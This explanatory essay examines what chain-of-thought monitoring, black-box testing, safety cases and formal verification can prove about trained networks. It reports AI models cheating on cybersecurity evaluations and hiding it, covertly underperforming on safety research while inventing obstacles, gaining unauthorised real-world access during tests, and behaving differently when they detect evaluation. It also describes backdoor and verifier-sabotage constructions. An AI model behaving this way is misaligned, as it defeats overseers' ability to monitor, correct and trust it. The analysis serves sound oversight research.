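Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408, a reader can follow the method and locate any mistake. If it writes only 408, the reader can't tell whether it calculated the answer or remembered it. Similarly, if a mortgage model writes "this applicant grew up in a poor area" before rejecting someone, a reader can see the rule without any special tools.

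A model's written reasoning can be very good evidence of what it has learned. In Yudelson and Ivanov's work, GPT-OSS wrote that it was about to cheat. But Kimi cheated without writing that it would, so an observer who relied on its written reasoning would have missed what it had learned.

AISI found the same weakness in more capable models. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and published the results in July 2026. All five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online. They often didn't reason about the cheating in writing, and some wrote almost nothing at the step where it happened. In less than half of cases, they named what they had done and called it wrong when asked afterwards. AISI describes its counts as lower bounds, so the true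 amount of cheating may be higher.

A model can apply many unintended lessons without writing out any steps. A network can apply a simple rule in a single pass through its layers, as Pomerleau's did when it steered by the grass. The model that learned nineteenth-century bird names could imitate the nineteenth century without writing that it was doing so. Written reasoning is most revealing when a task is too hard for a model to do without it, because the model must then write out at least some of the intermediate steps.

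Fewer tasks now meet that condition. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of their tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best previously tested model, the estimate was about 6 minutes. Solving a 40-minute problem involves many intermediate results, and in these tests none of them appeared in a form anyone could read.

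In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues examined where this ability comes from. They report that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead make a model better able to control what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from the text. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, they also stress that being able to change the text does not prove deception. Still, they expect written reasoning to become less useful for oversight as models become more intelligent.

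The link with pretraining is particularly inconvenient because pretraining is meant to improve text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that models that predict text better consistently do more work without putting it into words. Developers could hardly avoid this side effect without giving up the general improvement that pretraining brings.

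A flawed reward can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies this as a separate cause from others, such as accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning. A loophole in the objective can therefore teach the model an unwanted rule and also remove some of the written evidence for it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants developers to agree not to pass certain capability limits until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Developers could also use models that write out more of their reasoning. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model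 with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to follow but needs more computation for each answer, which gives a company that handles millions of requests a strong reason to choose the more powerful one.

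## What can testing establish?

Even when nobody can read the rules inside a model, its developers can run it on many cases and count how often it fails. This is black-box testing, which judges a system only by its outputs. If the developers find no failures, they can calculate an upper limit on how often the system will fail in future, but the calculation relies on assumptions that often don't hold for learned systems.

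### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* tests in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If this probability is below 5% for some value of *p*, a system that fails so often would rarely have produced a clean result. A tester who sees *n* passes and no failures can therefore reject that value with 95% confidence. The limit is the value of *p* at which the probability is exactly 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

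*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. A system that fails once in a million cases will still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

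### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone considered using neural networks in safety-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> for a mission of one to ten hours. If the probability is 10<sup>−9</sup> for ten hours, failures are ten billion hours apart on average. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is this low, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule.

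Repairing faults during testing doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli used records of a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its first six bugs were fixed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last bug would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

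Software tests can run faster than road tests, and Butler and Finelli accept that this helps in some cases. If a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Someone also has to check whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

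Specialists in software reliability broadly agree about these limits. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

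Engineers can try to reach a low failure rate by combining parts. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, even for programs that separate teams have written. The assumption is also doubtful for language models. Even the models that Chang and colleagues trained on different data often failed on the same jailbreaks, so one would be a poor backup for another.

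In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of American experts compares these requirements with what machine learning achieves. A leading image classifier correctly classifies 97% of a standard set of photographs, while safety-critical systems commonly require an error rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. The comparison is rough, since most misclassified photographs would not cause an accident, but the gap is enormous. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods can't close it alone, and that engineers have to design the rest of the system to cope with the errors. For example, a car could use radar where its camera is unreliable, or switch to a safer mode when its classifier reports high uncertainty. The report covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids as of the end of 2024, but not chatbots.

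The committee also finds that current components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Suppose that one case in 10,000 involves a child in a costume, and that a car's classifier always fails to recognise such a child. A set of 3,000 random tests would have a 74% chance of including no such case. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below one in a thousand, even though the classifier fails for every child in a costume.

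### Which tests count?

That calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of real use. If they aren't, the 3/*n* rule can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a car passes three million tests, all in daylight, but fails on 1% of night trips. If a fifth of real trips are at night, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, which is 2,000 times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

It is hard even to define a representative test for chatbots. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports on advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Test results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options. People also extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer to the fifth, which even three million single-question tests would not reveal.

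Engineers can build detectors that warn when conditions differ from those in training. But the National Academies committee points out that these detectors work only if the training data vary in every important way that real conditions will, which nobody can check before deployment.

Independence is a separate requirement. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 test questions and has a program make 1,000 variants of each. If all the variants of a question pass or fail together, the three million tests are worth only 3,000, and the limit is one in a thousand. With weaker links between them, a common approximation is

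effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of variants per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Even at a correlation of 0.01, three million tests are worth only about 273,000, so the limit is eleven times weaker.

Real failures do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during cybersecurity tests that one partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of these came from other kinds of test and training, so they give little information about how often Claude would do the same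 in another faulty simulation.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of tests with internet access. If a search or an automatic judge finds only a fraction *d* of the failures, the limit rises to 3 / (*n* × *d*), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit.

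### Identical answers before an update, different ones after

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the system that was tested. As the experiments with random seeds showed, training again with the same code and data can produce a different pattern of failures. Smaller changes matter too. According to the National Academies report, safety rules in most industries already require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system after changing it, and machine learning will require more of this because developers keep updating their models.

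Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee that a model will keep its good behaviour after a small, harmless update. This is because two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still change differently under the same training step.

To illustrate, suppose the shape-and-colour model now has two hidden units between its inputs and its output, and two copies compute the intended rule, output = *s*, in different ways. Copy A has one unit for shape and one for colour, and its output uses only the shape unit. Copy B's units compute *s* + 10*c* and 10*c*, and its output is the first minus the second, so colour cancels out. Both copies then train for one step, with a step size of 0.1, on an object with shape 1 and no colour, with a target output of 1.5.

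| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the update | *s* | *s* |
| Output after the update | 1.21*s* | 1.31*s* + *c* |
| Output on (1, −3) after the update | 1.21 | −1.69 |

In copy B, the update raises the weight on the first unit from 1 to 1.1. The colour terms no longer cancel, because 1.1 × 10*c* − 10*c* = *c*. Copy B now gets the mismatched object wrong, although the training example had nothing to do with colour. No test of the outputs could have distinguished the copies before the update.

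The proof uses the same trick on a larger scale. It writes one layer of a network as the product of two tables of weights, *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>, and inserts a third table *A* and its inverse between them:

(*W*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sup>−1</sup>)(*AW*<sub>1</sub>) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>

*A* affects the gradients but not the outputs. Under mild technical conditions, Bakman and colleagues can choose *A* so that one gradient step on any given data makes the network produce any given forbidden answer. Networks with more hidden units can hide more of these answers.

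They also trained language models of this kind by minimising the sum of two losses. One was low when the model answered well with its current weights, and the other was low when it answered badly after a single step of training on harmless, unrelated data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks, but failed them after one such step.

Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained these models to be fragile, and the theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training would produce similar fragility. For that to happen, a whole table of weights would have to take a rather special form by accident. The weaker problem, that updates erode safety training, is well documented. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a few harmful examples erased a model's safety training and even harmless fine-tuning weakened it.

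Testing the model again after each update would reveal the bad answers, since the theorem is only about predicting them. This is practical for a company that updates its model every few weeks, but much less so if the model keeps learning while people use it or if anyone can download the weights and train them further.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not they are testing it. Ofria's self-copying programs broke this assumption when they evolved to stop copying themselves on the inputs he used for testing. Language models have many more clues that they are being tested, such as the style of a question or an implausibly tidy set of files. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

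Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves what this does to the evidence from tests. The argument has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees a finite number of interactions, and only the model's behaviour in them.
2. The model receives some signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. The possible models include ones that act on this signal.

For any model that behaves well everywhere, the third assumption allows a second model that copies it whenever the signal indicates a test and does something else at other times. Both produce the same test results, so the tester can't tell from those results which model they have, only that it behaves well under these test conditions.

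Even when a model can't distinguish tests from real use, a finite test can't identify its full behaviour, because two models can give the same answers in the test and differ on a question outside it. But testers can still use a random sample of real questions to put a bound on how often the model fails. If the model can detect the test, even questions copied from real conversations may not produce the behaviour that real users would get.

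How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how reliably a model can recognise a test. The theorem concerns models with identical test results, so the badly behaved one must never misbehave during a test. If a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and it fails to recognise 1% of them, then 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore worthwhile even if they can't be made perfect.

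Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way, using only ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material. It complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was in an evaluation, and less consistently when the prompt only implied this. As with the fragile models, this shows that such a model can exist, not that one has arisen by accident. It is easier to see how one could, though, because a model that has learned to seek reward would have a reason to behave differently when it expects a grade. The theorem also covers models that treat tests differently merely because the prompts look unusual.

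### What a failed test proves

These problems all concern tests that find no failures. But one clear failure disproves the claim that a system never does something, even if the tests were few, unrepresentative and related to one another.

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often customers would see this. But those 9 runs were more than enough to show a serious problem. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. If all 43 runs had stayed within scope, they would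 have shown only that the rate of such actions under those conditions was below about 7%.

Careful comparisons can also reveal behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi describes how OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when working on AI safety, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The model's reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment. The researchers therefore built matched pairs of coding tasks, with one task in each pair presented as safety research and the other as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks.

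This comparison requires that the two versions of a task differ in nothing that matters except the description, but the tasks don't have to be a random sample of real work. It establishes that the description changed the model's performance, but not why. Marcus Williams, whom the post quotes, says there is no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may simply find these tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

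Limits on how often a specific failure happens are also useful. With 3,000 well-chosen tests, a developer can find out whether a medical assistant reveals a patient's records in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That rate may be low enough if a person checks each reply before it goes out. The National Academies committee recommends the same approach, in which engineers measure how often a component fails in a particular way and then build a system that can tolerate those failures. The tests provide no evidence about failures that the developer has not thought to look for.

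### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The most ambitious use of such evidence is to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published an argument of this kind in August 2026, covering its models as of July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

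Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supplements tests of behaviour with arguments that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that the models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

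METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

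The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities is easier to test than one based on its good intentions. Testers can give the model as much help as they can with a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds, although a model that deliberately underperforms could mislead them. But the argument stops holding as models become more capable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the sabotage risk from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was very low and agreed, partly because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. Such a record is little evidence of what a more capable model would do with opportunities that the earlier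 one never had.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report, this time with extensive access to unpublished Anthropic data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research.

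## What can a mathematical proof about a trained network establish?

Even three million clean tests leave almost every possible input untried. A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including an infinite one. The claim has the form

for every input *x* in the set *X*, the network's output lies in the set *Y*

For example, *X* might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness step per pixel, and *Y* might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A single counterexample, meaning an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*, refutes the claim.

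A proof is possible even though training is random, because a finished network has fixed weights and is an ordinary mathematical function. Unlike the statistical bounds from testing, a proof doesn't depend on how often each input comes up in use. If *X* includes the inputs of real use, the proof holds for them even if the network can distinguish tests from real use. But the proof applies only to those weights, so the developer needs a new one after every update.

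### Proving a bound by splitting

Suppose a network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and computes

output = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. Both ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is true but doesn't prove the claim. The bound is too loose because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which can't happen. Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem:

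| Inputs | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two halves cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1. Two short calculations have proved the claim for infinitely many inputs.

Splitting helps because each unit is then either on (passing its input through) or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and its largest output is easy to find. But each unit that could be in either state can double the number of cases, so ten such units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

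Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (*z* + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(*z*). Putting this line in place of both units gives

output ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The two *x* terms cancel, which proves the claim without splitting. The best verifiers (programs that search for such proofs) combine both ideas by bounding the output with straight lines and splitting only where the bound is too loose. They discard each part once they have proved the claim for it.

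### Collision warnings for aircraft

Until 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then proved properties of networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers (the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

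The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice between the tested points.

Reluplex lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a counterexample, then repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only if repeated repairs fail. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often determine the states of all the others.

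Katz and colleagues proved that, under two sets of conditions, 42 of the networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, they proved a limit on the score for carrying on when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. These proofs took about four and a half days in total, and the attempts on the other four networks ran out of time. The team also used Reluplex to find a fault in one network. After advising a weak left turn, it was supposed to repeat that advice or tell the aircraft to carry on if the vertical separation was large, but for one input it did neither.

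### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions, each about one network and one property. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 cases, found a counterexample in 1,182, gave one faulty answer and left 208 undecided. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

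| Network | Number of weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an older photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

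The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. The 18 questions about VGG-16 allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and a very small change leaves most units in the same state. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer weights but were much harder. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also multiply together values that depend on the input, so fixing units as on or off doesn't make them linear. The organisers of the vision transformer test had also removed the easy questions and most of those with known counterexamples.

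Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The most accurate network in one such group scored about 85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.42% for the small network that Jordan trained without this aim. When every pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps, the verifier could guarantee the right answer for at most 66% of the test images. For changes of up to 8 steps, the highest accuracy was 58%, and the verifier could guarantee the right answer for at most 35% of the images.

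#### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A late mistake in the verifier Agate made its counterexamples invalid and contributed to 955 such answers. The winning verifier gave one such answer, and vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Two researchers had developed vibecheck in two months using the AI system Claude Code.

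Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on the input, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another verifier finds a real counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. This could be a real advance, but so few of the questions had known counterexamples that the test would probably not expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. The organisers want verifiers to eventually write out proofs that a separate program can check.

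### How hard can verification get?

Katz and colleagues also prove that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Part of the argument is that a network can represent logical conditions. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*))

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. This is the condition "*a* or *b* or *c*". By combining many of these, a network can encode any puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a long list of such conditions. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

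This result is about the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify. In the competition, four verifiers even solved all 100 networks built to encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables.

The worst case for transformers can be far harder. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified kind in which each position in the text takes information from only one other position, whereas a real language model blends information from many. They show that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Nobody has ruled out a fast method for NP-complete problems, but mathematicians have proved that none exists for this one.

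The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers that can check the steps of an enormous count. The transformer's size grows fairly slowly with a number *n*, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> symbols. That is more than 4 billion for *n* = 5 and more than 10<sup>308</sup> for *n* = 10. A tester who tried every shorter input would wrongly conclude that the transformer accepts nothing.

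A real chatbot has a maximum prompt length, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But trying every prompt is still out of the question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> prompts of 100 tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach of practical verification, although they suggest looking for restricted kinds that can't encode such large counts. (For programs in general, some questions have no algorithm at all.)

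### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network, so it works for much larger ones. It changes how the classifier answers. Instead of classifying a picture once, the computer makes many copies, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network answers "cat" on a fraction *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, this majority can't change for any picture within a distance of

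*σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left, which is about 1 for *p* = 0.84. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture.

The worst case is a network that labels pictures "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and "dog" on the other. If 84% of the noisy copies fall on the cat side, the boundary is one standard deviation of the noise away from the picture, so the picture has to move that far before the vote is tied. The theorem establishes that no other network with the same *p* can lose its majority after a smaller move.

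Nobody can try every possible noisy copy, so *p* must be estimated from a sample. Suppose *σ* = 0.5 and the network answers "cat" on all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/*n* rule, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of that size is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to shift each of the 150,528 values in a typical photograph for VGG-16 by slightly less than one brightness step.

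Unlike the statistical bounds on failure rates, this guarantee covers every picture within the distance, however unusual. It also doesn't require representative test pictures, because the computer draws the noise itself, though it could still be wrong if that random sample is unlucky. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, far beyond what exact verifiers could do at the time. But the guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network's single answer, and each vote requires many runs of the network.

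### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another way to shorten a proof is to find out how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in 2024 with small transformers that receive a few numbers and have to output the largest. The obvious way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and each extra number multiplies this by 64.

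These models work roughly by paying most attention to the largest number and then copying it, so a proof can check the two steps separately. In outline, it checks that the model attends more to the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, by a wide enough margin, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. That takes a few thousand checks instead of 17 million. If this explanation of the models is wrong, the checks fail or give a weak bound, so a strong bound is evidence that the explanation is right, and a clearer test than interpretability researchers usually have.

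Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on models trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small, unexplained errors that followed no pattern. For example, if 100 parts of a model each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the total could be as large as 1. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, giving a total of about 0.1, but a short proof can't rely on this, so it has to allow for 1.

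For language models, researchers have so far proved things only about individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined whether sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, still describe the model correctly when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In their illustration, slightly rewording a request about growing a pathogen culture changes the strongest features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on these features would let the request through.

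Verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff took each layer separately and proved a limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations. In an early layer, the limit was about as large as the changes the synonyms cause in the model, and in later layers it was much larger. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after any such rewording.

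The autoencoder may not cause all of this. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, so the model's internal features themselves may have changed. In similar work, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of the attention in GPT-2's first two layers that hold under small changes to an input. All these results are still far from a proof about what a chatbot will write.

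### The network on paper and the network on a chip

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The deployed network runs on a computer that rounds, and the order of its additions may vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a result that is correct for the exact network can be false for the deployed one.

For instance, a common number format called single precision can't store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, so a computer that uses it calculates 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> as 0 instead of 1. Suppose an attacker adds the following term to a network's output:

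100 × (1 − (2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>))

In exact arithmetic, the term is always 0 and doesn't affect any proof. In single precision, with the operations in this order, it adds 100 to every output. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong guarantees about these networks. A more precise verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be analysing a different network from the one that runs.

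Without sabotage, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when a proof has almost no margin. The first example had a large margin, since the output was at most 1 and the limit was 1.5. But *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs images that a network misclassifies despite a supposed proof that it would not. Szász and colleagues cite later work that produced misclassifications just by reordering the operations.

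Fixing the order of operations, as Donaghy and colleagues did for Open-1B, makes the running network a single function again, but the verifier still has to account for rounding. A network that calculates with whole numbers would avoid most of this problem. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its results therefore lacked a strict guarantee.

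### A proof needs a specification

Even a perfect verifier needs someone to supply *X* and *Y*. This is easy for robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the answer. *X* contains every input within a chosen radius of an example, and *Y* contains every output with the same top answer.

However, a robust network can still have learned the wrong rule. The shape-and-colour model with weights (0.1, 0.3) relies mostly on colour. If both numbers in the example (1, 3) can change by up to *r*, its lowest possible output is

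1 − 0.1*r* − 0.3*r* = 1 − 0.4*r*

This stays positive for any *r* below 2.5, so the answer is provably robust up to that radius. The intended rule has weights (1, 0) and a lowest output of 1 − *r*, so it is robust only up to a radius of 1. The wrong rule therefore gets the higher robustness score. Beyond a radius of 1, the shape number can become negative, which changes the right answer, but the colour-heavy model may still give the old one.

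A designer who suspected that the network was using colour could specify a better property, that changing the colour alone never changes the answer. A verifier would refute it at once with the objects (1, 3) and (1, −3). This property compares the network's answers to two inputs. The competition's old specification format could not express such a comparison, but its new one can. A bank could similarly check whether changing only an applicant's old address can change a decision, but in both cases someone has to think of the feature first.

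The claim "the network has learned nothing unintended" doesn't define an *X* or a *Y*. To make it precise, the designer would have to list every unwanted rule or state which outputs are acceptable for every input. ACAS Xu came unusually close to having such a specification, because the lookup table already contained the intended advice. The fault that Reluplex found was a disagreement with this table.

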